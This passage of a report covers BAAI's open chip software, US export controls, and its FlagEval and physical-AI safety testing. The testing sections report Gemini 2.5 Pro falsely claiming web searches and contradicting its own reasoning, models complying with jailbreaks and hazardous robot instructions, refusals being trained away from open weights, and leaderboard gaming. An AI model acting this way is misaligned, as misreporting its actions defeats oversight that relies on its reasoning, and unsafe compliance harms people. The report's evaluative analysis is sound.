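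All the figures in the table are BAAI's own. In the same release, China Telecom, a partner, reported that new operators made its model generate text 26 per cent faster than Nvidia's native ones. Another partner, the IT company iSoftStone, reported cutting the typical delay between tokens by 14.5 per cent on newer Ascend chips. These results come from people who work on FlagOS and have an interest in its success. Researchers elsewhere have cited FlagGems in *Triton for MTIA* (2026), a paper on programming Meta's in-house AI chips, and *Trident* (2026), on running Triton programs more efficiently. These citations don't confirm the performance figures, but the code is public, so outsiders with the right chips can repeat BAAI's measurements.

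### Export controls and the Entity List

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A Chinese laboratory that depends on CUDA can lose access to new hardware if Washington restricts it, and its programs will not run on Chinese replacements without more work. The need for shared software became more pressing as Chinese chips improved. 雷峰网's *天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？* reported on an October 2026 demonstration in which a chip from Iluvatar CoreX matched Nvidia's H200, and predicted that competition would turn towards software and whole-system efficiency.

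BAAI itself came under US restrictions on 25 March 2025, when *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, put it on a list of organisations that the US government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. The rule says that BAAI and another Beijing company, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation, and developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. It does not identify the models or chips, or say which organisation did what.

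Suppliers now need a licence to send BAAI anything covered by US export rules, including some goods made abroad, and officials will normally refuse the licence. A committee of US departments can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

BAAI called the listing a "wrong decision without any factual basis" and described itself as a private non-profit, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). It also argued that its research was publicly accessible and that it had taken part in international talks on AI safety, according to Cheng's *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (2025). Neither point disproves the accusation. Armed forces can use public research, and an institute can publish most of its work while doing some for the military. But the US government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders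 judge the accusation.

FlagOpen was already two years old at the time of the listing, so the listing was not BAAI's original reason for working on shared chip software. But it gave the institute a direct interest in software that works without Nvidia's newest chips.

### What holds adoption back

Lin makes three arguments for shared software that do not depend on sanctions. A wider choice of hardware lowers prices. Chip makers can experiment more freely if they don't have to build all their software from scratch. And old chips stay useful for longer. At a Shanghai forum in July 2026, she said that about 80 per cent of installed AI computing power was not of the latest generation. Companies typically write off such equipment over five years, while new AI models arrive every month. If a new model runs only on new chips, the old ones may stand idle long before they have paid for themselves.

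Lin thinks the main obstacle is that too few people know about FlagOS, not that the technology falls short. She told Gao that many Chinese developers still depend on CUDA out of habit and do not realise that a workable alternative exists. BAAI is relying on partner companies to publicise FlagOS.

This is probably only part of the explanation. Developers with working CUDA programs have good reason to be cautious when nearly half of a batch of generated operators fails BAAI's standard. Lin also acknowledged that the industry has no standard way to calculate how much FlagOS saves, which makes it harder to justify to a finance department.

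Chip makers also have reasons to keep their own software. *直击WAIC｜平头哥开源真武AI芯片底层软件SAIL* (罗, 2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 T-Head published the code of SAIL, the low-level software for its Zhenwu AI chips, which the company says gets the most out of them. FlagOS can run on top of a maker's low-level software, so the two need not compete. But *From Single Cards to Full Systems* (Chen, 2026) reports that T-Head's vice president presented the company's goal as a "full-stack computing power system", and a chip maker needs less of BAAI's software as it builds more of the stack itself.

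### A national project and a global public good

FlagOS is a Chinese national project. At the launch of version 2.0, a BAAI representative said it would support the self-reliance of China's AI industry. A government notice, *2026年度“中央引导地方”及“新一代信息通信技术创新”专项众智FlagOS加速计划方向拟立项课题公示清单*, lists 45 projects proposed for support under a "FlagOS acceleration plan". The proposed recipients include subsidiaries of China Telecom and iSoftStone, the two partners whose results BAAI published. Public money can get companies to switch when none wants to be first, but it also means some early adoption reflects subsidies as well as the software's merits.

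The same code can still benefit people elsewhere, because it supports Nvidia's and AMD's chips as well as Chinese ones. Lin said that some foreign customers already buy AMD and Qualcomm chips alongside Nvidia's and are assessing Chinese ones, and that FlagOS could give them a neutral base. China would gain too, because its chip makers could sell abroad more easily. The software can serve both China and foreign users as long as it remains open and works well on everyone's hardware. That will be harder if its maintainers have to choose between tuning it for a new Chinese chip and fixing a problem on a foreign one.

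BAAI has looked for international partners. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with the Eclipse Foundation, a European non-profit that looks after open-source projects. In July, Mehdi Snene, an adviser to the UN's technology envoy, proposed a working group on open computing for developing regions. BAAI, the African Union's science council and others joined it.

The institute has also begun to train university teachers. Eleven from Africa completed the first course in April, and several went home to teach classes on FlagOS. Nearly 50 teachers from more than 30 countries attended the second, held in October with support from the UN Development Programme, according to 中华网's *30多国高校教师齐聚 智源研究院众智FlagOS全球AI开放计算师资发展计划第二期开班* (2026). The UN envoy said in 2025 that Africa had fewer than 1,000 graphics chips suitable for training AI models. Free software cannot make up for this shortage, so BAAI also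 lets African universities use idle computers in China over the internet. Anyone may copy the software, but these universities' classes depend on continued access to the Chinese computers.

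## FlagEval and the safety of open release

FlagEval is BAAI's platform for testing its own and other developers' AI models. BAAI launched it in 2023 for language models and later extended it to models that handle images, sound and video. Most of its tests measure what a model can do, and a smaller number check whether it refuses dangerous requests. Safety testing is especially important for an institute that gives models away, because nobody can recall published weights if a danger is discovered later.

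### How FlagEval scores a model

Objective tests have answers that a program can check, such as the solution to an equation or the output of a piece of code. They are cheap and easy to repeat, but a model can score higher if its training data included the questions, as Aquila2's did with GSM8K. They also can't show whether a video looks natural, so FlagEval relies on people for that. Synced reported that BAAI developed its human ratings of generated video with the Communication University of China.

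Human rating is slow, so BAAI has also explored using models as judges, including one called FlagJudge. A judge model typically receives a question and an answer, along with a reference answer or list of criteria, and returns a grade. It can grade far more answers than human raters can, but it may grade long or confident answers too highly, so researchers need to check a sample of its grades by hand.

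An arena shows a user two systems' answers to the same request and asks which is better. Zheng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *FlagEval-Arena*, describe BAAI's version, which covers language models and systems that generate other media from text. Arenas commonly turn such votes into ratings with a formula borrowed from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A's rating is 100 points above B's, A should win about 64 per cent of their contests. The rating measures what users prefer, which is not always the correct answer.

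In FlagEval Debate, models argue against each other. Experts assess the arguments and the audience votes, according to Hugging Face's *Letting Large Models Debate*. Memorised text helps a model less when it has to answer an opponent, although a persuasive model could still win with a false claim.

### The 2025 study of reasoning models

BAAI's FlagEval team and researchers at Peking University tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) lists Wang and Lin Yonghua among its contributors. The team wrote new questions or collected material that appeared online after most of the models were trained, to avoid leaked questions. It generally ran each question four times, because a model can reason quite differently from one attempt to the next.

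The table compares GPT-5, a closed model set to its highest reasoning effort, with the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which has open weights.

| Test | Items | GPT-5 (% correct) | DeepSeek-R1 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| College-course questions | 41 | 75.6 | 62.2 |
| New York Times Connections puzzles | 31 | 94.4 | 50.0 |
| Radio-style word puzzles | 19 | 72.5 | 51.3 |
| Unknown ciphers | 19 | 89.5 | 55.3 |
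| Programming problems | 36 | 74.3 | 16.2 |
| Following precise instructions | 57 | 88.6 | 64.9 |
| Conversations with several turns | 63 | 93.7 | 86.5 |
| Questions about long research papers | 103 | 79.6 | 86.7 |
| Obscure facts | 39 | 84.0 | 73.7 |

Some of these sets are very small. One cipher counts for more than five percentage points, and DeepSeek-R1's cipher score had a standard deviation of 10.1 points between runs. The programming scores also depend on input format as well as logic, because the checker failed some programs that had the right logic but read their input in the wrong format.

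The team also used GPT-4.1-mini to check the models' reasoning for problems. On the obscure facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to have searched the web in about 40 per cent of its answers, although it had no search tool switched on. On the radio-style puzzles, its final answer contradicted its own reasoning 15 per cent of the time. OpenAI's o3 got 86 per cent of the facts right but never declined to answer, so a user could not tell which answers were wrong. These findings matter for safety as well as accuracy, because a developer who reads a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour needs that reasoning to match what the model does.

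A further 281 questions involved images. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in the original group, at 61 per cent. Longer reasoning did not notably improve results on typical visual problems.

The text questions stopped being useful within months. In a single trial, the newly released Gemini 3 Pro answered every college question correctly and solved 97 per cent of the Connections puzzles. Some of the questions had been on the web for a while by then, but the team saw the same thing with a fresh set and decided to stop updating the text tests.

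### What the safety tests found

Safety accounted for 216 of the study's 905 items. Of these, 120 were plainly harmful requests, twenty in each of six categories that included cybercrime and chemical or biological weapons. The other 96 were jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get round a model's refusals. A refusal scored zero, and any other answer scored higher the more specific and convincing it was.

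The *FlagEval Findings Report* concludes that open-weight reasoning models "may tend to show more vulnerability". Its figures support this only weakly. If each of the 18 reasoning models counts once, at its highest effort setting, the seven open-weight models and the eleven closed ones both average 16 per cent on harmful requests, where lower is safer. On jailbreaks, the open-weight models average 22 per cent and the closed ones 15. The worst model, xAI's Grok-3-mini, was closed and scored 50 per cent on harmful requests and 76 per cent on jailbreaks. The best, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was open-weight and scored 1.7 per cent and zero. Developers can also improve quickly. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 64 per cent on jailbreaks with reasoning switched on, and its July 2025 successor scored 18.

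These results describe the models as their developers released them. That is most of what matters for a closed model, because users cannot change its weights. But someone who downloads gpt-oss-120b can train it further to stop refusing, and its score of zero doesn't measure how hard that would be. To measure the risk of open release, FlagEval would have to remove a model's safeguards and then test what the model could help an attacker do.

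### A tester with models of its own

In November 2026 BAAI extended its testing to physical AI, meaning models that control robots or predict what will happen around them, with a new system called REAL. In 界面新闻's *对话智源研究院王仲远* (2026), Wang said that a model with a 90 per cent success rate on a leaderboard may succeed 10 per cent of the time in a real workplace, and that even he often cannot tell which leaderboards to believe. He wanted a neutral third party to supply results that people could trust. He also said that nothing yet stopped developers from gaming the rankings in this field, which was one reason for building REAL.

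BAAI, however, has a stake in the results. On the day it published its first REAL rankings, it also launched Innata-0, a system for controlling robots, which it said came first on nine of 18 benchmarks. A tester in this position can favour itself without faking scores, by choosing tasks that suit its own models, letting its engineers learn the format early or delaying a ranking that would embarrass it. It may also be lenient with the start-ups that help to fund it.

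The first results show no sign of this. 周's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026) reported four rankings, and no BAAI model topped any of them. Kling 4.0 ranked first of 16 video-generating models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first of 30 models in reasoning about physical tasks, and Pi0.5 and InternVLA-A1.5 led the tests of robot control in simulation and on real machines. The top open model in the reasoning test was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot, whose founder once worked on BAAI projects. Kling comes from Wang's former employer, Kuaishou. Connections like these are hard to avoid in Beijing's AI industry, but BAAI should disclose them beside the scores.

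Outsiders can check the reasoning ranking fairly easily, because BAAI drew its 13,262 questions from 27 public benchmarks. But developers can train on public questions, and secret questions prevent that but require more trust in whoever keeps them. CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University's centre for international security, lists a "worrying turn toward closed benchmarks" among its topics. One solution would be for an outside body to hold the secret questions and run them on BAAI's models. BAAI already has suitable contacts, since it has supplied test data and models to Singapore's AI Verify Foundation.

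### Wang on AGI and physical harm

Wang's recorded comments on safety are mostly about robots. In the interview with 贝壳财经, he said he once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, to take forty or fifty years. ChatGPT led him to shorten that estimate to four or five years from 2023. He now thinks a form of AGI may already exist, given what recent models can do in programming, mathematics and science, but that it is mostly confined to the digital world.

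He argued that physical AI needs stricter safety because physical harm may be completely irreversible, whereas digital harm can sometimes be repaired. A robot bringing an old person a cup of water, for example, has to know whether the water is scalding and whether it might spill. He considers it BAAI's duty as a non-profit to work on safety limits earlier than companies do. 北京商报's *物理AI有了新考场* (2026) reported his view that people increasingly judge what models produce, make the final decision and bear the responsibility.

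BAAI published its safety tests for physical AI on 24 November 2026, along with a white paper. The test set, Embodied-SafeWorld, has 21,600 samples covering nine kinds of risk, according to 网易智能's *智源推出REAL物理AI开放创新平台* (2026). Older robot safety rules deal mainly with the machine itself, for example whether it collides with something or drops what it holds. Li Chaozhuo, who leads BAAI's centre for trustworthy AI, said a robot can obey all these rules and still hurt someone. BAAI therefore tests whether an action would harm people, an approach it calls 人感安全 (roughly, "human-sense safety").

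For each test, a language model writes a hazardous task, and the robot's model reasons about it and generates a video of what it would do. Models and people both score the response. 央视新闻's *聚焦应用安全 具身智能评测体系发布* (2026) showed two models responding to an instruction to lay a lamp's power cord across a burning candle. One did nothing, while the other carried out the instruction precisely and scored zero.

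A robot that never moved would pass this test, so a useful assessment also has to include safe tasks that look dangerous. Safe behavior in a video is also weaker evidence than safe behavior by a real robot, whose gripper can slip. Even so, the tests let developers measure a common-sense hazard, and they are a much larger effort than the 216 safety items of the 2025 study.

### BAAI's other safety work

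Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman, has a longer record than Wang on the risks of advanced AI. He co-wrote a paper on the subject in 2021 and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He later said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that BAAI's spending does not match this position and that the institute "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research".

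BAAI has nevertheless taken some institutional steps. In March 2024 it hosted a dialogue in Beijing at which Chinese and foreign scientists proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. That June it said it would open Emu3, a model that understands and generates text, images and video, gradually and after safety evaluations, thereby accepting that a release can depend on the result of a test. In June 2026 雷峰网 listed a biosecurity agent among four agents that BAAI had developed, but did not describe what it does.

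### The misuse objection

A company that offers a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, ban accounts and fix a weakness for all users at once. It gives up all three when it publishes the weights. A model learns to refuse harmful requests through training, and anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing by using examples of harmful requests with helpful answers. If the developer later finds a serious danger, it can take down the download page but can't recall the copies people already have.

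Attackers do use open models. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. The agency said that good security practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen.

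Defenders of open release can find support in the same report. The attackers' use of resold access suggests that some would have managed without open weights. Only the marginal risk counts against a release, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. Suppose attackers make 2,500 attempts a month with existing tools and 2 per cent succeed, giving 50 successful attacks. If a new open model is cheaper to run and raises the attempts to 3,000, the successes rise to 60 at the same success rate. The marginal risk of the release is ten successful attacks a month, even if attackers use the new model in all 60.

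This reply is sound for a single release but weaker for a long series. The next developer will compare its model with a world that already has 60 successful attacks. After five such releases the total has doubled to 100, though each developer could truthfully say it had added only ten. The example also shows why the lack of novel attacks is only partly reassuring, because making known attacks easier also does damage.

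A second reply is that open weights let outsiders find faults. The FlagEval study is a modest example, since its researchers could read the full reasoning of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open models but only summaries of Gemini's. Finding faults helps improve future models and warn current users, but it does not fix the copies that attackers hold.

Open release also prevents a few companies or governments from deciding who may use AI. This argument is serious for countries without a leading laboratory, although free models can also create dependence. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of experts' comments on the World AI Conference in July 2026, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote that the popularity of Chinese open-source tools gives Beijing a chance to make the world rely on Chinese technology. A country that has a copy of the weights can at least keep using them if relations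 with China worsen.

Developers can also reduce the danger before release. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Attackers should find it harder to restore missing knowledge than to undo a model's refusals, because they have to supply the material. But the previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the new model's gain. This is probably because skill at hacking comes largely from general skill at programming.

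The Chinese government may make some of these decisions. Schaefer expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that Xi's speech at the conference was his first known specific mention of losing control of AI. She thought it unclear whether the reported plans to limit access to open models came from worry about safety or about technology leaking abroad. The motive would affect the rules, because a safety rule would restrict dangerous models for everyone, while a rule against leaks might keep even a harmless model in China.

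### From embedding models to frontier weights

In his interview with 贝壳财经, Wang gave examples of accidents but did not discuss the deliberate misuse of open weights. BAAI's closest answer to that objection is its plan to test Emu3 before opening it. Any account of how the objection applies to BAAI's various releases is therefore an inference.

This argument has little force against BGE. An embedding model could help a thief search stolen documents or a censor sort messages by topic, but it generates no text and has no refusals to remove. Many similar models are available, so withdrawing BGE would hardly hinder either use. Aquila2 can write fraudulent emails, but newer open models write better ones, so its marginal risk is close to zero today, though it may have been higher in 2023.

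FlagOS makes large models usable on more chips, including models whose safeguards someone has removed. The software itself contains no dangerous knowledge, so its risk depends on which models are in circulation. Withholding it would be a poor way to control those models, because it would burden every legitimate user, while attackers could still use Nvidia's software.

Publishing test suites carries a less obvious risk. Attackers can use a list of successful jailbreaks until developers fix the weaknesses, and someone could use a collection of hazardous robot tasks to train a robot to perform them. BAAI could publish its methods and a sample of the questions, and keep the most dangerous questions for controlled testing.

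The objection is strongest against a frontier model with open weights. An equally capable tool may not be freely available yet, so the model's marginal risk can be large, and a mistaken release can't be undone. BAAI no longer competes to build the best language model, so it avoids the hardest version of this decision. It may still face a similar decision about models for robots. If physical harm is as irreversible as Wang says, a model that controls machines in people's homes needs especially careful testing before anyone publishes its weights, including tests of how it behaves after others retrain it.
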